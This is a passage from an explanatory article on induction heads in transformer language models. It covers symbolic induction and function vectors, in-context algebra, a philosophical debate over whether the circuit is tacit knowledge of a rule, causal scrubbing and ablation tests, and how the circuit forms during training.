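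Yang and colleagues found a similar sequence of stages in two harder tasks. In one, Llama-3.1 70B had to continue letter strings in which "i j k" becomes "i j l". Retrieval alone can't complete this task, because the next letter of the alphabet may not be in the prompt. Feedforward layers after the retrieval heads seem to supply that letter.

In the other task, which used synonyms and antonyms, individual heads were more specialised. Symbolic induction heads with high scores for synonyms tended to have low scores for antonyms (a correlation of −0.63), whereas their scores for ABA and ABB tended to rise together (0.54). The model seems to use the same general mechanism for different relations, but not one set of heads for all of them.

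### Whether these heads represent variables

Across all heads in Llama-3.1 70B, the symbolic induction score correlated only weakly (0.11) with the prefix-matching score for ordinary induction heads, but strongly (0.86) with the function vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads are essentially function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task shown by the examples. Here the task would be something like "repeat the first item".

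This overlap is a reason for caution, because a function vector may combine a relation with the prompt's format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, in three formats: examples in English, examples involving another language, and multiple-choice questions. They ranked heads once by patching and once by how similar each head's outputs were for the same relation across formats. In Llama-3.1 70B, the top 20 heads on the two lists shared no members, and the top 100 shared only six.

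The two groups also had different effects when the researchers added their outputs to a new prompt whose last word was "salty". A vector for opposites taken from the patching-selected heads on multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points. The vector from the other group raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. A head can therefore contribute to the right answer in one format without representing the relation in a way that carries over to another.

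Opiełka and colleagues didn't test ABA patterns. The classifier result shows that Yang and colleagues' heads represent something that carries over to new tokens, so there is strong evidence that this representation doesn't depend on particular tokens. But the ABA prompts all used the same layout, so its independence from the layout remains untested.

Patching also doesn't show what the role is. In both patterns, A is the first item in the group and B is the second, so a head that signalled "repeat the first item" would have the same effect as one that represented a variable A. Yang and colleagues accept something close to this, since they describe the roles as pointers to content stored elsewhere. If a variable is a place that different items can fill, as in Marcus's one-unit network, such a pointer can refer to a variable. But finding one wouldn't show that the model has a more abstract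 symbol that it could use independently of the items' places.

An intervention can also make a mechanism look less important than it is. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a small transformer that learns made-up functions from its prompt, such as one that turns "B S D" into the colours for D, B and D, for any arguments B and D. The model tracks each argument's place separately from its identity. When the researchers swapped the places of two arguments inside the main circuit, its attention moved to the other argument as predicted, but accuracy only fell from 94% to 76% because other heads did similar work. The model could apply a function to new arguments, but its accuracy fell to chance when the function symbol moved from second to first place.

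### Algebra with tokens that change their meaning

What a pretrained language model has already learned about its tokens is hard to exclude. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, excluded it by giving tokens a new meaning in every sequence. They trained small transformers on lists of facts such as "kc = f", meaning that combining k and c gives f. The facts come from finite groups, which are sets whose elements combine under certain rules, as hours on a clock face combine by addition. Each sequence assigns 16 tokens to the elements at random, so "k" might be two o'clock in one sequence and five o'clock in the next.

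Todd and colleagues focused mainly on a model with four layers and eight heads per layer. If "kc = f" has already appeared, the model can answer "kc =" by copying, and a single head in the last layer does most of the copying. Patching that head's output into a sequence with nothing to copy raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08.

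This head needs a more selective match than the basic induction circuit. Every question ends with an equals sign, so a head that matched only that token would attend to the answers of all the earlier facts. This one finds the fact with the same two elements, and what it does depends on which facts are available:

- If "kc = f" and "ck = f" both appear, the head attends to the exact match.
- If only "ck = f" appears, it attends to that fact and copies f. The average patching effect is smaller, at 0.48.
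- If neither appears, it often attends to its own position and promotes no token strongly.

Copying from a reversed fact works in many groups, but where order matters, the head copies a wrong answer. More than 97% of the time, the head promoted the token it attended to, whether or not that token was correct. When the researchers inserted a false fact, "kc = j", alongside the true one, the head promoted both j and f.

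The model also solves problems that it can't solve by copying. One method uses the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, as zero does in addition. If the sequence contains "dc = c", then d is the identity and "dp =" must give p. One head raises the scores of both d and p, and the copying head lowers the score of d. Since a head's matrices are fixed, what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream must cause the copying head to lower a token's score instead of raising it.

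Another method is elimination. Suppose a group has three elements, u, v and w, and the sequence contains "vu = v" and "vw = u". The question is "vv =". Combining v with different elements never gives the same result twice, so the answer can't be v or u and must be w. No earlier fact has w as its answer, so copying an earlier answer would not work.

Todd and colleagues found one subspace for the elements that belong to the group and another for the answers already ruled out. Swapping the first subspace between sequences produced the predicted answer up to 99.8% of the time. They had trained the subspace to produce that result, so the figure is less surprising, but separate classifiers could also use it to identify which elements belonged to the group.

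To see how much each method could explain, they wrote a simple program for each and applied the programs in turn, so that each handled only the questions the earlier ones had not solved. The first two columns of figures show the share each program solved, averaged over different numbers of facts. The last column shows the model's accuracy on sequences of 50 facts designed to test that method.

| Method | Ordinary sequences | Sequences with nothing to copy | Model's accuracy |
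|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the exact fact | 67.9% | – | 100% |
| Copy the reversed fact | 12.1% | – | 98.0% |
| Use the identity element | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99.0% |
| Eliminate other answers | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97.0% |
| Chain several facts together | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60.2% |

Copying could solve 80% of ordinary questions, so a test that didn't exclude it would mostly measure copying. The model's other methods don't depend on the groups used in training. The model was nearly perfect on new groups with eight elements, but when copying was impossible, it scored close to zero on systems whose elements combine without any of the rules of a group.

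### How literal induction relates to the richer mechanisms

In the algebra model, the head that does literal copying also copies from reversed facts, a kind of inexact match, when it can't find an exact one. This fits the idea that richer forms of in-context learning are looser versions of induction. Identity recognition and elimination fit it less well. Todd and colleagues point out that attention heads were already known to lower the probability of certain tokens, but that here the choice of tokens depends on relations the model has inferred within the sequence. In their training runs, the model learned to promote the elements of the right group before it learned to copy, and learned to rule elements out only after that.

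In large language models, continuing an ABA pattern seems to be more separate from literal induction. The three-stage mechanism uses the examples in the prompt to determine whether to repeat the first item or the second. This gives it a limited ability to learn a relation from the prompt, which the basic induction circuit lacks.

The two kinds of head may not be completely separate. Most heads in a large model perform neither function, so a correlation of 0.11 across all heads is compatible with a few doing both. Yin and Steinhardt's training results also suggest that the two kinds may share an origin. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary induction heads only with their symbolic induction heads, not with retrieval heads. Retrieval heads are more likely to overlap with ordinary induction heads because they also find a position and copy its token, though they choose the position by its role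 instead of by the preceding token.

A direct test would ablate ordinary induction heads, leave the heads in the three-stage mechanism intact, and check whether the model can still answer "wo". Models trained with HAPAX, the method that stops rewarding exact repeats, would allow a second test. HAPAX still rewards a model for predicting the second "ga" in "ga ti ga", because "ti ga" has not appeared before. If such a model learned ABA patterns as well as an ordinary one despite copying poorly, then learning them would not require literal induction.

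## Does the circuit amount to tacit knowledge of a rule?

A complete lookup table makes the same predictions as an ideal induction circuit, but only the circuit seems to follow a rule. The philosopher Martin Davies used the idea of tacit knowledge to explain what this difference could be. As Budding explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Davies's account distinguishes three relations a system can have to a rule. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. It represents the rule explicitly if it contains a statement of the rule and consults it, as an expert system looks up facts in a database. It has tacit knowledge of the rule if it contains no such statement, but the rule describes the causal structure that produces its outputs.

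Conforming to a rule is a weak condition, since the same behavior can fit more than one rule. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about pointy ears and to one about slitted pupils. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule better predicts its answers, but not what inside the network produces them. The induction circuit roughly conforms to a copying rule but contains no statement of it, so it remains open whether the circuit amounts to tacit knowledge of the rule.

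### A language with a hundred sentences

In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine challenged Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules. Different sets of rules can fit a speaker's behaviour equally well. If the speaker can't state any of them, it is unclear what would make it true that one set guides the speaker and the others don't.

Gareth Evans illustrated the puzzle in 1981 with an imaginary language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences such as "John is happy" and "Harry is sad". One theory of the language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has twenty axioms, one for each name and one for each predicate, and derives the meaning of a sentence from its parts. Both theories give the same meanings, so anyone who understands the language conforms to both.

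Evans looked for the difference in the causes of a speaker's understanding. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter that applies this debate to pictures, explains that he required a distinct disposition for each axiom, with a single internal state underlying it. If a speaker knows the short theory, one state helps explain why they understand all ten sentences about John, and losing that state would affect all ten. If a speaker knows only the list, each sentence has its own state, so they could stop understanding one sentence and still understand the rest.

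Davies turned this into a general condition in 1987, the mirror constraint. It requires the causal structure behind a speaker's judgements to match the structure of the derivations in the theory:

- Suppose the axioms that yield the meanings of some sentences also yield the meaning of a further sentence.
- Then the states that explain the speaker's judgements about those sentences must together be enough to explain a judgement about the further one.

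For example, the axioms behind "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" also yield the meaning of "Harry is happy". A speaker who knows the short theory and understands the first two sentences has everything needed to understand the third, even on first hearing it. A speaker who knows only the list would need a further state to understand it.

Davies then described a counterexample to this condition, a person whose brain stores each of the list's hundred axioms in a separate compartment. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and nutrients reach them along the rows and columns. Blocking the row for "John" would destroy all ten sentences about John, just as the short theory predicts, although the person knows only the list.

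To exclude this case, Davies also required that if the person changes their judgement about what one sentence means, the same states must explain corresponding changes for related sentences. In the grid, changing one compartment leaves the other 99 unchanged.

The number of revisions a change requires can distinguish even two theories of almost the same length. Suppose a theory has ten axioms for names, ten for predicates and one for combining names with predicates. A speaker who knows this theory could change the method of combination everywhere by revising one axiom. In the 20-axiom theory, each predicate's axiom contains its own method, so the same change would take ten revisions.

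### From sentences to pairs of tokens

Induction raises the puzzle on a much larger scale. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of A and B. A list would need an entry for each pair, such as "if 'blick dax' came earlier and the current token is 'blick', predict 'dax'". A single copying rule covers them all, and other theories fall between the list and the single rule.

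| Theory | Number of axioms | What the failure of one axiom would affect |
|---|---|---|
| A list of pairs | About 2.5 billion | One pair |
| A separate copying rule for each A | 50,257 | Every pair that starts with that token |
| One copying rule and a code for each token | 50,258 | All pairs if the rule fails, or every pair containing the token if its code fails |

On the standard account of the circuit, a transformer most closely matches the theory that has one rule and a code for each token. The same heads handle every pair, but they operate on vectors the model learned separately for each token. A model can therefore fail to copy "SolidGoldMagikarp" and still copy almost everything else, because that token's code is bad but the rule is intact. Likewise, on Evans's short theory, someone who has never learned the name "Harry" can still know how names and predicates combine. Undertrained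 tokens therefore count more against the claim that the rule holds for every token than against the claim that the model tacitly knows the rule.

The mirror constraint also implies that if a model can continue "blick dax … blick" and "wug fep … wug", the states involved should be enough to continue "blick fep … blick" and "wug dax … wug". Repeated random sequences roughly test this, since they put familiar tokens into pairs that probably never occurred in the model's training data. The constraint doesn't guarantee that the model can continue "dax blick … dax", because a model with separate input and output vectors might process "blick" well as input without being able to produce it.

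A complete list would also be too big for the circuit. An attention head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 parameters, so two heads have one parameter for about every 6,400 pairs. Even the whole model, with about 124 million parameters, has one for about every 20 pairs. The circuit must therefore use the same parameters for many pairs. Beckmann and Queloz use the term "principled understanding" for when a model stops relying on memorised facts and develops a circuit that connects them. But the circuit could still be a patchwork of rules, each covering a different class of tokens.

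Davies requires a common cause that corresponds to the pattern in the behaviour, so it is also not enough that every pair passes through the same matrices. Because the pattern here is copying, the shared matrices have to match and copy in the same way for every pair.

### Testing the standard account

Causal scrubbing tests whether an account of a component includes everything that matters. Any account implies that some of the component's inputs are irrelevant. Researchers replace those inputs with what the model computes on an unrelated text. If the account is right, the model should predict as well as before.

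A causal scrubbing study of induction heads used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including two apparent induction heads and one previous-token head. The researchers tested it on web text, at positions where the current token was one for which copying tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they ran the induction heads on unrelated text. They scored each account of the heads by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

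The simple account claims that the induction head's query comes only from the current token, its key only from the preceding token by way of the previous-token head, and its value only from the token at the attended position. Testing these claims together recovered 35% of the gap, and the researchers then refined the account in steps.

| Account (each row adds to the one above) | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
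|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Treat three first-layer heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Allow for contexts where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

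Some of the missing information is a by-product of how first-layer heads work. These heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its vector in a regular way. The induction heads have probably learned to adjust for this. Three of the first-layer heads attend to all copies of the current token, which has nearly the same effect as attending to the current token alone. The induction heads also seem to match on more than one token, so a repeat of "D urs" is a stronger match than a repeat of "urs".

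The previous-token head doesn't always attend one step back. In "I've", for example, "ve" attends to "I" and skips the apostrophe. The head also behaves unusually around quotation marks, "a", "an" and "to".

At 35%, the simple rule is a poor description of what these heads do on ordinary text. The researchers were not surprised, and some of the people who had proposed the simple account guessed the result roughly correctly when they heard about the experiment. The account was least accurate for the query and most accurate for the value, so the match step departs from it more than the copy step does. The researchers also think the heads do things other than induction, so part of the shortfall may be unrelated to copying.

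Most of the refinements fit a richer rule that still treats tokens alike, such as one that matches on three tokens. The exceptions for quotation marks and words like "an" don't fit such a rule, because they depend on particular tokens. Allowing for them raised the key's score by only three percentage points, which suggests they are a small part of the mechanism.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the heads use a rule rather than a lookup table. The accounts specify which inputs reach the heads, but not what the heads compute from them. A head that looked up each pair in a table would need the same tokens, so it could also recover 100% under the simple account.

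### Damage and revision

If one common cause serves all pairs, damaging it should impair them all. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) comes close to testing this in GPT-2 small. It grouped the model's heads using only their weights, and the known induction heads were concentrated in one group of 30. The researchers froze this group's outputs while the model read 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. This removed 94.7% of the benefit the model gained from the repetition, whereas freezing comparable random groups removed a median of 1.9%. They found the same pattern in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

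A few pairs could have survived without being visible in an average over random tokens, but the damage is very broad. If the model stored pairs separately throughout its layers, freezing about a fifth of its heads should have left many pairs intact. The result is still compatible with those 30 heads applying many separate rules. Freezing a head is much like blocking the nutrients in Davies's example, because everything that depends on the head fails, whether the head applies one rule or many.

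A revision test would be better evidence. Researchers could retrain only the induction heads on a few hundred pairs, so that a second "blick" makes "dax" less likely rather than more. If one rule serves all pairs, pairs left out of the retraining should reverse too, whereas if the circuit consists of many rules, pairs outside the retrained classes should mostly stay the same. Because the pairs share weights, retraining would probably disturb the other pairs in either case, so researchers would need to check whether those pairs change in the same direction and by a similar amount.

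### Several heads with the same job

Most models have several induction heads, so the common cause may not be a single component. In *Reading Without a Reader*, disabling the top induction head harmed copying significantly more than disabling random heads in three of the eight models. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not statistically significant. Together with the damage from freezing 30 heads, this suggests GPT-2 relies on a group of heads that can partly replace one another.

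Copying may be spread even more widely. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads one after another, starting with the lowest copying scores. Total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the start, as if nearly every head contributed. But a head can have a good copying score without attending to the right place, so this is weak evidence about induction. The 2025 paper treats the prefix-matching score as the better way to identify induction heads.

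Redundancy alone doesn't count against tacit knowledge. If three heads each copied every token, the model would implement the same rule three times, as an aircraft may carry three flight computers running the same program. Disabling one head might change little, but this wouldn't show that the rule plays no causal role.

If instead one head copied names, another numbers and another pieces of code, different pairs would have different causes, and a theory with several rules would match the circuit better than a theory with one. Researchers could check this by disabling heads one at a time and measuring whether copying gets worse mainly for particular classes of tokens.

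Feucht and colleagues give some evidence of such a division, since concept induction heads can copy ordinary English words but not random tokens. A model can therefore copy a repeated English word and a repeated random string correctly through partly different mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz regard such "parallel mechanisms" as a reason to think that any understanding in these models is very unlike human understanding.

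### When matching is a matter of degree

In Evans's example, a theory either yields the meaning of a sentence or doesn't. An induction head copies some tokens more strongly than others, but a graded rule could still describe it. The rule might raise the logit of each earlier token according to how similar its predecessor is to the current token. This single rule would produce stronger copying for some pairs than for others, so uneven accuracy doesn't prove that the pairs have separate causes.

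If the entries of the match matrix M could take any values, the graded rule "follow the similarities in M" would just restate a list. The rule explains something only if the similarities have a simpler source. In GPT-2 small they do, because a head computes all 2.5 billion entries from 64 numbers for each token as a query and 64 for each token as a key. But the rule that best describes this head is then to copy what followed a similar token, which differs slightly from copying what followed the same token.

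### Davies's objection to networks

By 1990, Davies's account had three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule:

- **Semantic description:** the system's input and output states represent something.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several transitions from input to output share a pattern, one mechanism in the system explains them all.
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs that fall under the pattern share a property that leads the system to process them with that mechanism.

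Davies argued that networks with distributed representations fail the syntactic condition. Such a network represents coffee as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Inputs about coffee therefore have no property common to them all, so nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles them.

Budding replies that this condition is stricter than necessary. A weaker version requires only that inputs with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, which can be enough for the network to process them in the same way.

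Budding cites as preliminary evidence a 2022 study of GPT-J by Meng and colleagues, who located where the model seemed to store facts and then edited its weights there. One edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Most edits also changed the model's answers to paraphrases and left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the answers to all prompts about a fact had a common cause. This is close to Davies's revision test. But Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the original method may not reliably locate the common cause.

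This evidence concerns stored facts, so applying the conditions to induction heads requires a further argument. The circuit easily meets the semantic description condition in a thin sense, because its states represent which token is at which position, even if the token is a made-up word.

A transformer meets even Davies's strict syntactic condition for individual tokens at the input, because "coffee" starts with the same embedding wherever it appears. Later layers add context to that vector. Induction heads in a large model read vectors that many layers have already changed, so it may be that only the weaker version of the condition holds there.

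The copying rule itself fits Budding's version less easily. The prompts "blick dax … blick" and "wug fep … wug" fall under the same rule, but their tokens need not have similar meanings or nearby vectors. In both prompts, the token just before an earlier position is the same as the current token. The match step responds to this relation because the query and key have a large dot product in both cases.

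The circuit can meet the syntactic condition without relying on similar meanings if a shared relation counts as a shared property. But if the condition requires every input to contain the same pattern of activity, even an ideal induction circuit would fail it. The relational reading seems more reasonable, because the condition is meant to explain how the right inputs reach the common mechanism, and the dot product explains that.

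### Whether this is knowledge

Meeting all three conditions might still not amount to knowledge. Knowledge normally involves belief, and people can use a belief for many purposes. Someone who believes that texts repeat themselves could use that belief to compress a file or look for plagiarism. The induction circuit uses its rule only to predict the next token, which doesn't require a concept of repetition. Evans and Davies discussed similar doubts about people's tacit knowledge, since speakers can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts to state it.

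Budding sets these doubts aside and uses "tacit knowledge" to mean a causal structure that explains behaviour. Budding also mentions a stricter usage, in which a system's knowledge is tacit only if nobody could describe the relevant structure, even in principle. The induction circuit's knowledge would then be explicit, because researchers can describe the circuit, even though the model contains no statement of the rule.

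Under the causal definition, "tacit knowledge" still has testable consequences, because certain pairs should fail together under damage and change together under revision. But this definition sets a low standard for knowledge. A thermostat has a state that represents the temperature and one mechanism that turns on the heating whenever the room is too cold, so it arguably has tacit knowledge of a rule too.

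## How the circuit forms during training

A transformer starts training with random weights and no induction circuit. The weights change in many small steps, but the circuit usually forms within a short stretch of training, and the model's predictions change as it forms.

### The phase change

In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, this phase change came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was only 1% or 2% of the way through training for the large models. Over the same period, prefix-matching scores rose sharply and the models learned to use context much better. Predictions had largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, but after the phase change they kept improving well past that point.

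The change is large enough to show in the training loss, even though the loss averages over all kinds of predictions. The loss normally falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. During the phase change, the curve briefly steepens again, which leaves a small bump. Olsson and colleagues found this nowhere else in training, and one-layer models, which don't form induction heads, had no bump. The bump didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, such as the learning rate, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change.

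To test whether the timing depends on the circuit, Olsson and colleagues used the altered architecture that blends each key with the one before it. Each head gets one extra trainable number, α, which the function σ converts into a fraction between 0 and 1. The head then replaces its key at position j:

- new key(j) = σ(α) × key(j) + (1 − σ(α)) × key(j−1)

If σ(α) is close to 0, the key at "dax" is nearly the key for "blick", so the head can find "dax" without help from a previous-token head. One-layer models then went through the phase change, and deeper models reached it sooner, which suggests that the circuit normally forms later partly because it needs a previous-token head.

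### Why formation is abrupt

An induction head can't find "dax" by searching for "blick" until an earlier head has written "blick" at the position of "dax". That record is of no use to the induction head until it searches for it, and even a perfect match doesn't help unless the head can then raise the logit for "dax". Training strengthens each part only to the extent that this lowers the loss, so each part gets a weak signal while the others are weak.

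A simple model shows how this produces a sudden change. Suppose the circuit's strength is the product of three numbers: a for the previous-token head, b for the match step and c for the copy step. The best possible strength is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training then changes a at this rate, and b and c in the same way:

- rate of change of a = bc × (1 − abc)

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, a grows at a rate of about 0.01. If b and c were already 1, a would grow at a rate of 0.9, 90 times as fast. When the three numbers grow together, their product takes 5.0 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.008, another 3.1 to reach 0.125, and only 1.4 more to reach 0.73. With b and c fixed at 1, a rises fastest at the beginning and gets from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units.

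Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a version of this model with vectors instead of single numbers, then tested the idea in small two-layer transformers. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The transformer had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. The transformer soon learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time before rising abruptly to 99.99%.

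Singh and colleagues tested which parts of the circuit delay the rest by supplying some working parts from the start of training and letting the model learn the others.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| The previous-token head's attention | Everything else | Much the same |
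| The whole previous-token head | Match and copy steps | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copy step | Previous-token head and match step | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copy step | Match step | Almost smoothly |
| Previous-token head and match step | Copy step | Smoothly, with no plateau |

The match step and the copy step each developed smoothly, or nearly so, when the rest of the circuit was already in place. The circuit's abrupt formation therefore seems to come from the model learning several interdependent parts, rather than from it learning any one part suddenly.

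Singh and colleagues found that learning to copy can also delay the phase change, although earlier work had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy to learn. Adding characters to the task slowed the match step but not the copy step, and adding labels did the reverse. Either change postponed the phase change. Since a language model has to be able to copy any token in its vocabulary, they suggest that a larger vocabulary may make induction heads form later.

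Models may form several induction heads because they learn faster that way. In these experiments, any one of the second layer's eight heads could learn the task alone, but the model learned faster with all eight.

### Three quantities out of nineteen

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyses a similar task mathematically. The model receives N pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to return its label. The researchers used a simplified transformer with two layers and one head per layer. If the item vectors have 64 entries, this model has 114,688 weights.

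They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, however long the vectors are. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the average over all possible data, and that the data favour no direction over any other. In experiments, only three of the 19 quantities became large, and together they make up an induction circuit:

- One makes each label's position attend to the item just before it, as a previous-token head does.
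- One makes the final item attend to the label whose position has recorded a matching item.
- One passes the label found there to the output.

When the researchers held the other 16 quantities at zero, the circuit formed in almost the same way, and slightly sooner.

Under some further assumptions, they also proved that the copy step forms first, then the match step and finally the previous-token head. The copy step can start to form because an untrained head spreads its attention evenly and returns an average of the whole prompt. This average contains a little of the correct label, so passing it to the output lowers the loss slightly. On their plateau, the models that Singh and colleagues trained similarly gave equal weight to the two labels in the sequence.

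The match step can then start from an equally faint trace. The theorem assumes that the final item repeats the item in the last pair, whose label is at position 2N. Before training, the first head attends evenly, so that item makes up 1/(2N) of what the head writes at the label. The head writes none of the item at earlier labels, since a transformer can't attend to later positions. With 100 pairs, the trace is only 1/200 of what the head writes, but it is enough to favour the right label. The training signal for the match step is proportional to 1/N², because both this trace and the correct label's share of the average shrink as N grows. Once the match and copy steps work, the previous-token head gets a strong training signal and forms quickly.

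The total time to form the circuit therefore grows with the square of the number of pairs. The researchers' experiments agreed with this prediction. The three steps may happen in a different order in language models, where a previous-token head can have other uses in ordinary text before an induction head exists.

### Transplanting parts of the circuit

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, supplied parts of the circuit to a language model with 127 million parameters. They trained a donor model on 100 million words of English, then copied parts of it into a model whose other weights were random. They gave this second model a new tokenizer and new embeddings and trained it on 30 million words. Starting from the complete donor instead of random weights improved the model's predictions considerably. The table shows how much of that improvement each transplant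 achieved.

| Parts copied from the donor | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer, previous-token heads and induction heads | 79% |

The first layer matters because its feedforward part writes the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use that vector to attend by position alone. Without the first layer, the previous-token and induction heads together gave only 15% of the improvement.

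With the first layer in place, the induction heads helped barely more than random heads unless the previous-token heads were included. The previous-token heads helped even without the donor's induction heads, probably because the model could then learn induction heads quickly. Fittschen and colleagues also built a similar circuit by hand, using measurements from the donor but none of its weights. A model that started with this circuit did as well as one that started with the whole donor, which is strong evidence that the benefit came from the circuit rather than the donor's knowledge of English. The advantage shrank after about 15 to 30 million words, once models with random starting weights had formed similar circuits.

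### What the training text must contain

Those models formed the circuit after far less text than the ones Olsson and colleagues studied. Much of the variation between models may come from how much text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many combinations of batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). They fitted a formula for the number of tokens after which induction heads begin to form:

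- tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by about 55% but lowers the number of updates by about 23%. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

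Longer contexts also reduce the number of updates in this formula, which seems to contradict the result that formation time grows with the square of the number of pairs. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, but it also gives the model more text per update and, in natural language, more repeated word pairs. In their experiments, these benefits outweighed the difficulty. Induction heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, perhaps because word pairs rarely repeat in so little text.

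To find out how much repetition the circuit needs, they generated text from the statistics of English word pairs and varied two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that are a second A, after an earlier A B. Reliability is the probability that B follows this second A. The boundary between success and failure was approximately:

- required reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 10%, this gives a reliability of about 37%, and at 1%, about 89%. The boundary is approximate, since heads did form at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%. Reliability matters more than frequency. Heads formed when the frequency was 10% and the reliability 90%, but not when the frequency was 90% and the reliability 10%, although B completes a repeated pair equally often in both cases. Copying what followed a word last time helps little if something else usually follows it next time.

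When the underlying process chose each word independently of the previous one, repetition alone did not give any head a high prefix-matching score, even with both properties at 90%, though other measures showed partial signs of induction. Near the boundary, induction heads also formed more easily if a few words were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and if words in the same category had similar continuations.

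Real training text contains plenty of material that helps induction heads form. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sample contributed to induction heads in models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples included LaTeX, XML, database records and a meaningless string that repeated the same four letters. Skipping the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner, while skipping or repeating random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all cases, so the influential samples affect how fast the circuit forms more than whether it forms.

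### Repetition that damages the circuit

When a text repeats itself, a model can predict it better by looking back at earlier tokens. But if the same text appears many times during training, the model can memorise it instead. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of which appeared only once. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters had nearly as high a loss on new text as a model less than half its size, even though 90% of its training tokens were still unique.

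Repeated training data harmed copying far more than prediction overall. Hernandez and colleagues tested models on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times in a row. When repeated text made up only 3% of training tokens, the most harmful number of repetitions made models copy as badly as normally trained models up to three times smaller. Their overall loss was no worse than that of a model 15% smaller. Prefix-matching scores also fell, on average to the level of a model about a third smaller. In the worst cases, seeing more copies of the paragraph didn't improve the model's predictions.

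The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that text repeated only a few times is hard to memorise and a tiny sample repeated very often takes up little of the model's capacity, while in between, memorising is possible but takes up much more. Memorising may also weaken the training signal for induction, since a model that has memorised a passage gains little from looking back at an earlier copy. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, or how much of the loss in copying came from damage to the heads. They show that the same training objective can favour either memorising passages or learning a general copying procedure, depending on the data.

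### Abrupt behaviour and gradual change

A sudden change in behaviour doesn't require an equally sudden change in the weights. In the model with three numbers, doubling each number makes their product eight times as large. The metric can also make the change look more sudden than it is. Aoyama and colleagues point out that accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so it stays the same if the correct token rises from last place to second out of 50,257.

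The change can also appear much later in training when the test is demanding. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, gave models a prompt of 50 random strings, repeated the beginning of one, and checked whether the model reproduced its last six tokens. Accuracy stayed low until about 10 billion training tokens and surged at 15 billion. The token-loss difference, which usually rises as induction heads form, had settled after 1.85 billion. Part of the surge may come from requiring all six tokens to be correct. A model that copies each token correctly half the time gets all six right less than 2% of the time. At 70% per token it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 90% about 53%.

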